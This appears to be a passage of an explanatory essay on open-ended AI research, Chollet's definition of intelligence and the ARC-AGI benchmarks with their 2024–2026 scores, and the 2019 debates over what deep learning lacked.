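Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general intelligence first, although he was very unsure. He also thought it was more dangerous, because its makers would have less control over the values of the resulting system. So far the most general systems have come from training on human writing, with people choosing the design and the learning method. Clune's forecast is hard to score because he allowed that the manual approach might need only a few parts, and said that it would then look more like his own. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* argued in 2025 that the case for open-endedness still holds, because models trained on fixed data often do well only on tasks similar to that data.

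### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Language models offered a new answer to the question Clune had left open. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using them to pick tasks that are both learnable and interesting, since their training data includes a great deal of text about what people find worth doing. A robot could keep learning to push the same box to slightly different spots, but a language model can identify when such tasks have become dull.

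*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) went further by having a language model write the tasks. The model sees a few related tasks from an archive and writes a new one, including the code for its simulated world. A language model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. The researchers likened this to a scientist checking the literature before publishing.

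Worlds written in code aren't restricted to POET's short list of settings, although the simulator still limits what can happen in them. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, instead uses a neural network to generate a world that a person or an agent can move around in. It works from a user's description in words, so someone else still has to choose the problem.

The second check in *OMNI-EPIC* relies on the view that judging a solution is often easier for language models than producing one. Boden had predicted that evaluation would be harder for AI. Both could be right if models are good at recognising what people already consider interesting but poor at recognising value in something unfamiliar. A model trained on human writing might have rejected some of the stranger intermediate forms that evolution built on.

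### Programs that rewrite their own code

Some recent systems apply similar ideas to software. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code. Its makers reported that the agents' score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

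The archive keeps many lines of descent, much as POET did. But the system selects agents by their scores on two fixed coding tests, and parts of the search process never change. AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose improvements to algorithms, also depends on an automatic score for each candidate. These programs invent new ways to meet a standard that people have set.

### Can agents do open-ended research?

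Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents would do without an automatic score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent, which had six days, $3,000 of model use and its own computing budget. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

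The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early attempts. The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into trouble. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments, and did not look for another. Instead, it argued that no such detector could work, which one of the original authors called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

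A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This suggests that they were better at finding faults than fixing them, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

Kirgis and colleagues traced these failures through the agents' logs but still disagreed about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) also uses agents' records to measure how they conduct an inquiry.

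Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledged that this could have influenced the design. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. That agent found a real data set, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it then spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The team plans further tests with newer models.

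An earlier system had seemed to do better. In 2025 AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop whose reviewers did not know which papers were machine-written, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The original authors, who had spent months on the questions, were stricter judges. They had also supplied those questions, so the agents never had to find a problem worth six days of work.

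## Does skill at a task show intelligence?

A program that gets a research paper accepted, as AI Scientist-v2 did in 2025, may not be able to write another on a different question, though a person who did so usually could. The same doubt applies to programs that win at Go or label photographs. In November 2019, Chollet made the general argument that skill at a task does not measure intelligence. He also proposed a definition of intelligence and published a set of puzzles to test for it, so his expectations can be compared with what happened.

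### The argument from chess

In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". Chess seemed an obvious example. In 1973 the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a champion program would need them too. Deep Blue later won by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Chollet wrote that researchers had learned from its success how to build a chess program but little, if anything, about human thinking.

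He argued that because nobody is born knowing chess, a human champion must have learned it using abilities that also work for other things, so it is safe to infer intelligence from a person's play. Psychologists have also found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But a program's makers may have worked out a method themselves and written it into the program, or trained the program on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. A program can therefore play chess well without general abilities, so it is a mistake to infer intelligence from its play.

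Chollet compared a hand-written program to a sheet of paper with a proof on it, where the intelligence belongs to the mathematician and not the paper. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans had worked out how to solve such puzzles and put the method into the program, so its results were evidence of his intelligence, not the program's.

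### Buying skill

Chollet described two ways for developers to increase a program's skill without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge of the task, which he called priors, or give the program more practice, which he called experience. Deep Blue's makers relied mainly on priors, while OpenAI relied mainly on experience for its Dota program. The Dota program still lost to strategies that ordinary players found within days.

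To show how far practice alone can go, he described a lookup table that pairs situations from a game with good actions. When a situation isn't in the table, the program uses the action stored for the most similar one. This is a simple form of learning. With enough entries the program could play any video game well, because developers can generate as many game situations as they like. But extra entries don't improve how it judges similarity, so they leave it no better prepared for a different game.

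A table like this quickly becomes impractical outside games. If ten numbers describe a situation and each can take ten values, the table needs ten billion entries to cover every case. Describing a street scene takes far more than ten numbers, and nobody can generate real traffic at will.

Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar to this table. He accepted that later methods based on them might generalise better, but said that beating people at another game would not show this. To do that, researchers would have to measure how much knowledge and practice a system had needed, and how much the test differed from its training.

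### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet used "generalisation" to mean handling situations that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguished several degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its method fully covers in advance | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task | A network that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
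| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a field of related tasks | A robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A human being |

François Chollet thought machine learning had reached local generalisation and that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation. GPT-2 was hard to classify because it attempted tasks it had not trained for. But it did most of them badly, and training on web pages full of translated phrases is a kind of practice for translation.

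A fair test has to present a situation that is new to the developers as well as the system. Otherwise the developers can solve the problem themselves, as Evans did. Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not help if developers know all of them in advance, which was Chollet's objection to GLUE and to the standard set of Atari games.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

If skill is the wrong thing to measure, the obvious alternative is how efficiently a system acquires it. Chollet defined intelligence as this efficiency over a chosen range of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and the difficulty of generalising. His formula is:

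intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E) ]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | The value people place on skill at the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving it |
| Σ p | A sum over the courses of training that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty, or how far a solution must go beyond what fits the training |
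| P | Priors, or how much of the solution the system starts with |
| E | Experience, or the new and relevant information it receives in training |

The probabilities lower the scores of unreliable learners. A system gets roughly half the credit if only half of its likely courses of training lead to the required skill.

Chollet measured the last three terms by the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S given X) is the length needed when X is already available. Let S be the shortest solution to the task, and R the shortest rule that would have worked perfectly in training. Then:

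GD = H(S given R and the starting system) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S given the starting system)] / H(S)

E = sum over training steps of [H(S given the system now) − H(S given the system now and the new data)] / H(S)

Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long. If the starting system contains enough relevant knowledge to leave only 900 bits to specify, P is 0.1.

One of Chollet's examples illustrates generalisation difficulty (GD). A program has to label points on a line, and it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits both points is "true if above zero", but this rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The more a solution has to add to the shortest rule that fits the training data, the higher GD is. If that rule already solves the task,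 GD is zero and the task contributes nothing to the system's measured intelligence.

Efficiency matters when two learners end up equally skilled. Chollet imagined a fast learner that needs ten training steps and a slow one that needs a hundred. If the slow learner sees something again because it failed to absorb it the first time, both exposures count as experience. The table uses made-up numbers and adds a third learner that knew most of the solution at the start.

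| Learner | Training steps | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Slow | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.12 |
| Well prepared | 3 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All three learners reach the same skill, but the fast learner scores about eight times as high as the slow one. The well-prepared learner needed the least training but gets the lowest score, because its built-in knowledge raises P and also lowers GD by leaving it less to work out.

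The result also depends on which tasks go into the average. Chollet did not think any intelligence was universal. He compared the human mind to a fit human body, which can climb mountains and swim across lakes but cannot survive on Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow. He therefore proposed judging machines on the range of tasks that people can learn.

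### Can anyone calculate it?

In *On a measure of intelligence*, the computer scientist Gurevich (2024) pointed out a source of imprecision in the formula: program length depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language adds at most a fixed amount to every length. But Chollet divides one length by another, so the added amount can change the result. If the two programs for a task are 1 and 100 bits long, its generalisation difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes both programs a million bits longer, the difficulty is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, which moves the same task from one end of the scale to the other.

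Even if people agreed on a language with as little built-in knowledge as possible, no program could calculate H for every input, or always come within a fixed distance of it. Gurevich did not think this ruined Chollet's approach, because its main ideas do not depend on the formula. He also reported a reply from Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, who asked what real-world phenomenon the model was meant to capture. Chollet had said he wanted a definition to guide research and did not claim his was the only correct one.

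The formula is more useful as a list of things to control in an experiment. To compare two systems, Chollet recommended choosing tasks that both can learn, fixing a level of skill, and counting how much experience each needs to reach it. Since priors are hard to measure, he advised comparing only systems that start with similar ones. For comparisons with people, he relied on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that infants start out with some grasp of objects, of agents that pursue goals, of small numbers and of basic geometry.

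This is a reasonable way round the measurement problem, but it suits language models badly. They are trained on far more text than any person could read, and Chollet counted such pre-training among the ways to get a high score without general ability. His formula penalises only knowledge that is relevant to the task, so most of that text might hardly matter for a puzzle with coloured squares, but nobody knows how to work out which part does.

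### The "AI effect"

Defenders of AI have long complained that critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this the AI effect. She wrote that each time someone made a computer play good checkers or solve a simple problem, a chorus of critics replied, "that's not thinking". Another writer, Reed, said, "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright."

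Chollet replied that Reed would deserve the compliment, because a person has to use general intelligence to get that good at chess, while a chess program does not. The program's makers used their intelligence to create it, and people who praise it are mistaking the product of intelligence for intelligence itself. He argued that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a wide range of new skills.

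This answers the charge for chess. Newell had a reasonable belief about what chess required, and Deep Blue showed it was wrong, so changing one's mind about chess was not an evasion. But the reply could become an excuse, because a critic can say of any success that the machine must have had too much knowledge or practice. Chollet, like Shevlin and colleagues, tried to guard against this by setting a test in advance.

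### A puzzle from ARC

The 2019 version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, contained 1,000 puzzles. It is unrelated to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is also called ARC. Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second exactly. Developers could see 800 of the puzzles, and Chollet kept the other 200 private.

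*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a simple puzzle from the collection. Each grid has three rows of three squares, with one grey square in each row. The version below uses colours chosen for illustration, with G for a grey square and a dot for a black one.

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, before | . . G | . G . | G . . |
| First example, after | all green | all yellow | all red |
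| Second example, before | G . . | . G . | G . . |
| Second example, after | all red | all yellow | all red |
| Third example, before | . G . | . . G | . G . |
| Third example, after | all yellow | all green | all yellow |
| Test, before | . . G | G . . | . G . |
| Test, after | ? | ? | ? |

A row turns red if its grey square is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. The colour doesn't depend on the row's own position, since the top row turns green in the first example and red in the second. The answer is therefore a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

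Each puzzle has an easy rule, but the solver has to find it from three examples, and the next puzzle will have a different rule, so a lookup table is nearly useless. The puzzles also avoid words, familiar pictures and anything else that people learn from a particular culture. Chollet reported that three people with high IQs had solved every puzzle between them, and that no machine learning method of the time appeared suited to the test.

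Chollet acknowledged weaknesses in ARC. Many of its puzzles might share ideas, leaving room for shortcuts, and he had not measured how much generalisation each one required. He also had not shown that success at ARC would predict success at anything else. He guessed that a program with human-level scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this highly speculative. As support, he noted that similar tests predict how well people do at other mental tasks, though he had rejected this kind of inference for chess. A test can predict a person's other abilities because human abilities are correlated, and a machine's may not be.

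### From 20% to nearly 100%

Chollet expected a public contest to reveal any shortcuts quickly, and the first, in 2020, largely did. The winner wrote a collection of grid operations, such as rotating a shape or filling a gap, and had a computer try combinations until one fitted the examples. This solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet's team later found that about half had been solved by at least one entry, mostly through similar searches. Solving those puzzles was therefore weak evidence of anything resembling human reasoning.

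Language models did badly on the test at first, then improved quickly once companies trained them to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with much more computing power. Chollet's team released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the original became known as ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it has 135 of them, and a player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

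score for a level = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The scoring penalises trying everything until something works, so a score of 30% does not mean the model solved 30% of the games.

| Date | Version | Best or leading score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (contest winner) |
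| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% (o3, with extra computing) |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up) |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up) |

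The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the Astra figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. These figures may no longer be the highest, because OpenAI has released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi calls the latest at the frontier in *AI #197*.

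### Why one model can have two scores

Astra's two results differ because each used a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records so they still fit.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% on OpenAI's own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The title's "tripled" does not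 match the rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, which is almost fivefold, so those two figures may come from different sets of games.

Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that the company reported the cost and had not developed them for the test. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. This distinction is sensible because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and restoring that reasoning gives them no information about the rules.

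People can make a system skilled at a particular game by building in knowledge of that game. A clear example is an experiment, described by The Decoder, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handwritten harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Did the models learn to solve new problems?

The first two versions of ARC were poor predictors of performance on the third. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, noted that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this gap came from the harness and some from stricter scoring, so it overstates the difference in ability. Even so, a model could be excellent at finding rules in fixed grids and much worse at finding them by acting. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* similarly describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence".

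Companies could also prepare for ARC-AGI-3 once they knew its format. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was known, and The Decoder suggested that the company might have trained it on similar games, though there was no evidence that it had used the test itself. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, provides a partial check. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type, but his results could not show what data Anthropic had used.

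Astra's results are harder to explain away. ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Longer reasoning also made it cheaper to run, because it finished games in fewer moves. On the standard harness, its medium setting scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, while its maximum setting scored 62.7% and cost $26,098.

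In 2019 Chollet predicted that a solver might work in a similar way, by writing small programs in a special language and testing them against the examples. He thought people would have to build the language by hand and include ideas such as objects and counting, but Astra produced its own notation. He was partly right about the method, though people had to supply less of it than he expected.

### Does a right answer show that a model understood the rule?

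A person who has solved the grey-square puzzle could also explain the rule or spot a mistake in someone else's answer. Beger and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models. They used the 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles meant for training and gave each model five further tasks, which in the grey-square puzzle would look like this:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that colours the rows correctly for any grid of this kind |
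| Classification | Judge whether each of five new before-and-after pairs follows the rule |
| Generation | Invent a new pair that follows it |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much |
| Inversion | Work out from the coloured rows where the grey squares could have been |

The next table shows how often each model solved the original puzzle, and how often it passed all five further tasks.

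| Model | Original puzzle | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84–89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84–89% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |

Kimi had the lowest score on the original puzzles but did about as well as Claude on all five tasks combined. Claude and Gemini had similar scores on the original puzzles, but Gemini scored about 20 points higher on all five combined. A right answer therefore did not show how flexibly a model could use the rule.

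Some of the drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Giving it five different tasks once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it was given the same type of task five times. Varying the tasks therefore revealed only a modest number of extra weaknesses.

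The researchers also found that models contradicted their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but then got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because an answer that breaks the rule will nearly always disagree with a program that follows it, but it does show that many errors did not come from a consistent misunderstanding. Each task was also a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing the program it had written.

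The models did far worse on 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, passing all five tasks on 1% to 8% of them. When shown wrong answers that people had produced for these puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% as correct. Some of those answers may have fitted another rule that the examples allowed. This could happen with the grey-square puzzle, which one existing program extends to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That rule fits all the examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it.

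Beger and colleagues did not give the five tasks to a representative group of people, so there is no human score for comparison. They mostly used low reasoning settings to limit costs, and they tested models older than Opus 5 and Astra. Their results are good evidence that a high ARC-AGI-1 score overstated how well those models could use a rule, but not evidence of how far the models were from human performance.

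### The 2019 argument after ARC-AGI-3

The record supports Chollet's central claim that a score alone does not show how a system acquired its skill or how far the skill extends. The claim applies even to his own test, ARC-AGI. People solved part of ARC-AGI-1 by brute-force search, and models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 still struggled when the puzzles became games.

His view of neural networks has held up less well, because systems based on them have gone beyond the local generalisation he attributed to them in 2019. A system that could only look up similar cases should have failed on hidden puzzles with new rules, however much data it had. By July 2026, models were solving more than 90% of these puzzles on two versions of the test. Training on similar puzzles may explain some of this success, but it is hard to see how it could explain nearly all of it, particularly Astra's play in unfamiliar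 games.

Replacing a test each time models pass it looks like the AI effect. ARC Prize says its benchmarks must advance with the models because they are meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. ARC-AGI-3, at least, has a good defence, because it is close to what Chollet described in 2019. He wrote then that fixed puzzles were too limited and that a better test would be interactive. He also proposed giving game-playing programs related games that the programs' developers had never seen, and measuring how much practice the programs needed.

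Counting actions measures the experience term in Chollet's formula, and on these games Astra now learns about as efficiently as people do. But neither the action count nor the score measures how much relevant knowledge Astra brought from training. Critics can attribute its success to this prior knowledge, and defenders can reply that people have prior knowledge too, from evolution and years of play. No one can settle this dispute using Chollet's definition until someone finds a way to measure prior knowledge.

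The answer also depends on how general intelligence is defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems already have it because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he applied several definitions and found that the claim held only under one based on performance and failed under one based on learning efficiency. He did the scoring alone, and the evidence predates ARC-AGI-3. Astra's results would now make the judgement on learning efficiency much closer for this kind of game. But ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person can, and small grid games cover very few of those skills.

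## What did researchers think was missing?

Chollet's definition of intelligence made efficient learning the goal but did not explain how to build a machine that achieves it. By early 2020 several other researchers had proposed answers. They mostly agreed on what was wrong with neural networks but disagreed on how to fix it. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared a Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was also a critic. In *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning*, Bengio (2019) complained that networks needed too many examples, relied on people for their high-level concepts, and made errors that revealed a "very shallow and superficial" understanding.

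### Marcus and Davis: symbols and built-in knowledge

In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed starting with systems that can represent time, space, causes, physical objects and people. Developers would then add methods of reasoning, connect them to perception and language, and finally build a system that learns from everything around it, as a child does. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus explained why he thought learning from data alone would not be enough.

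His simplest example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers. It trains on 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and the correct output is always the input itself. The network then copies 1110 correctly but turns 1111 into 1110. Every training number ended in 0, so the network learned to end every answer in 0. It also learned nothing about a final 1, because training adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and an input of 0 leaves the weight unchanged.

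Both the network's rule and the human one fit the four examples, so the network has made no logical error, but it misses the rule people find obvious, which is to copy the input. A programmer can write that rule in an ordinary program with a variable, as output = x for any x. Marcus called such operations symbol manipulation and argued that children perform them too. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-olds who had heard patterns like "la ta ta" recognised the same pattern in entirely new syllables.

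Marcus wanted hybrid systems that use deep learning to learn from data and symbols to represent rules. He did not want to write all knowledge by hand, and he acknowledged that Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to set down common sense in logic, had produced little despite thousands of person-years of work.

Marcus argued that networks trained on text made errors because they lacked an internal model that keeps track of things as they change. For evidence, he pointed to GPT-2, which read that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and put the new total at seventeen. Google's chatbot Meena, which trained on almost ten times as much text, named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite. Marcus had warned in *Deep Learning* in 2018 that the field might be approaching a wall. He cited a test of sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage. Adding a distracting sentence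 to the passage cut their average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

By 2020 he thought that expecting such internal models to emerge from ever more text was "like waiting for a miracle". He predicted that AI systems without structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", a claim that later systems could clearly disprove. Another part of his position is harder to test, because he would also count a successful neural network as a victory for symbols if it turned out to contain parts that work like variables.

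### Lake and colleagues: models of causes

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) distinguished recognising patterns from building models. Recognising a pattern is enough to predict a label or a reward, but a causal model also lets a person explain what happened and imagine what would happen in other circumstances. Lake and colleagues suggested that people learn quickly because they build on the basic grasp of physics and of other people's goals they had as infants, combine familiar parts into new concepts, and get better at learning with practice.

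Researchers illustrated the gap between machine and human learning with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of play, DeepMind's Atari program, DQN, scored less than 10% of what a professional game tester scored after about two hours' practice. An improved version eventually scored much higher, but it also learned slowly.

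| Hours of play | Improved DQN's score, compared with the professional's |
|---|---|
| 2 | Below 3.5% |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | 46% |
| 924 | 83% |

Pressing buttons at random scores about 1.5%. Two of the researchers watched a couple of minutes of expert play on video and roughly matched the professional after 15 to 20 minutes of practice. A person can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

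A reviewer objected that people come to the game with years of relevant experience, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point, because a machine should also bring knowledge to a new task. They left open whether developers should build in that knowledge or networks could acquire it from earlier tasks. Their diagnosis would therefore be wrong only if a program learned unfamiliar games in minutes without anything like a causal model.

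### Bengio: deliberate reasoning

In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference on 11 December, Bengio (2019) borrowed a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made famous. System 1 thinking is fast and unconscious, like recognising a face, while System 2 thinking is slow and deliberate, like doing long multiplication. Bengio associated current deep learning with System 1 and future deep learning with System 2. In the abstract, he pointed to soft attention, the weighted averaging that Transformers use, and to progress in deep reinforcement learning as tools for building systems that could reason and plan.

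He also wanted networks to discover causes, and proposed using changes in the world as a clue. Suppose people carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, and the share of rainy days rises from 20% to 60%. A model that predicts umbrellas from rain has to update only the chance of rain. A model that predicts rain from umbrellas has to update everything, because the share of days with umbrellas rises from 26% to 58% and the chance of rain on such a day rises from 69% to 93%. The model with the correct causal direction needs fewer changes and adapts faster, so a program can identify the cause by comparing how quickly the two models adapt.

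### Russell: four breakthroughs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, listed the conceptual breakthroughs that he thought AI still needed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

- Language and common sense. A machine needs knowledge to understand what it reads, but it has to read to get most of that knowledge.
- Cumulative learning of concepts and theories. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, while most learning programs started from raw data.
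- Discovering actions. A person going to a conference plans in large steps, such as getting to the airport, and not in millions of muscle movements. A machine would have to work out such steps for itself.
- Managing mental activity, which means deciding what is worth thinking about and for how long.

Russell did not expect faster computers to close these gaps, because a poor algorithm on a faster machine only produces the wrong answer sooner. His list is harder to score than Marcus's prediction, since he did not give a test for each item.

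### Sutton: the bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thought that building human insights into machines was the mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from 70 years of research that general methods able to use more computation work better "by a large margin". In his account, building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program helps for a while, but progress then levels off and a simpler method based on large-scale search or learning overtakes it.

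Chess, Go and speech recognition had all followed this course. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling cost of computing, which lets methods that can use more of it keep improving. He advised against building in ideas about space or objects, the ideas Marcus and Davis wanted to start with.

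The AI Index, citing an analysis by OpenAI, reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000 times in total. At the earlier rate of doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. An increase of 300,000 times is about 18 doublings, which take just over five years at 3.4 months each, so the measurements must have ended around 2017. Growth of more than eleven times a year was also too fast to last. Epoch AI later estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024.

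Gopnik said in 2019 that recent advances had come mainly from more data and computing power. Bengio likewise attributed them largely to "brute force", according to DeepLearning.AI's *Interviews & Essays*. Both agreed with Sutton about what had driven recent progress, but they saw it as a reason to look for new ideas.

Marcus replied that Sutton's examples all came from closed problems such as games and labelling objects. He doubted that the same methods could handle a one-off emergency like Apollo 13, when the astronauts had to improvise an air filter before they ran out of breathable air. He also classed AlphaGo as a hybrid, because its tree search is a symbolic method and its networks played worse without it. Sutton saw Go as a success for search and learning, so both men could cite AlphaGo as support and it could not settle their argument.

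Bengio (2020), in *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, took a middle position. He held that no intelligence is completely general and every learner needs some built-in assumptions, but that simple assumptions apply more widely than specialised ones. Convolution, which treats all parts of a picture alike, is a simple assumption that even Sutton accepted.

### The debate of December 2019

Marcus and Bengio debated for two hours on 23 December 2019 at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, according to Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*. A year later, according to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus described the question as whether big data and deep learning alone were enough to reach artificial general intelligence. The two barely disagreed on the question as Marcus worded it. Twelve days before the debate, Bengio had asked in his NeurIPS slides whether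 larger data sets, larger models and faster computers would be enough, and had noted that AI was still far from human level.

AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that Bengio and Marcus agreed on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and history. DeepLearning.AI's *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* likewise reported that both men accepted the two camps needed to collaborate.

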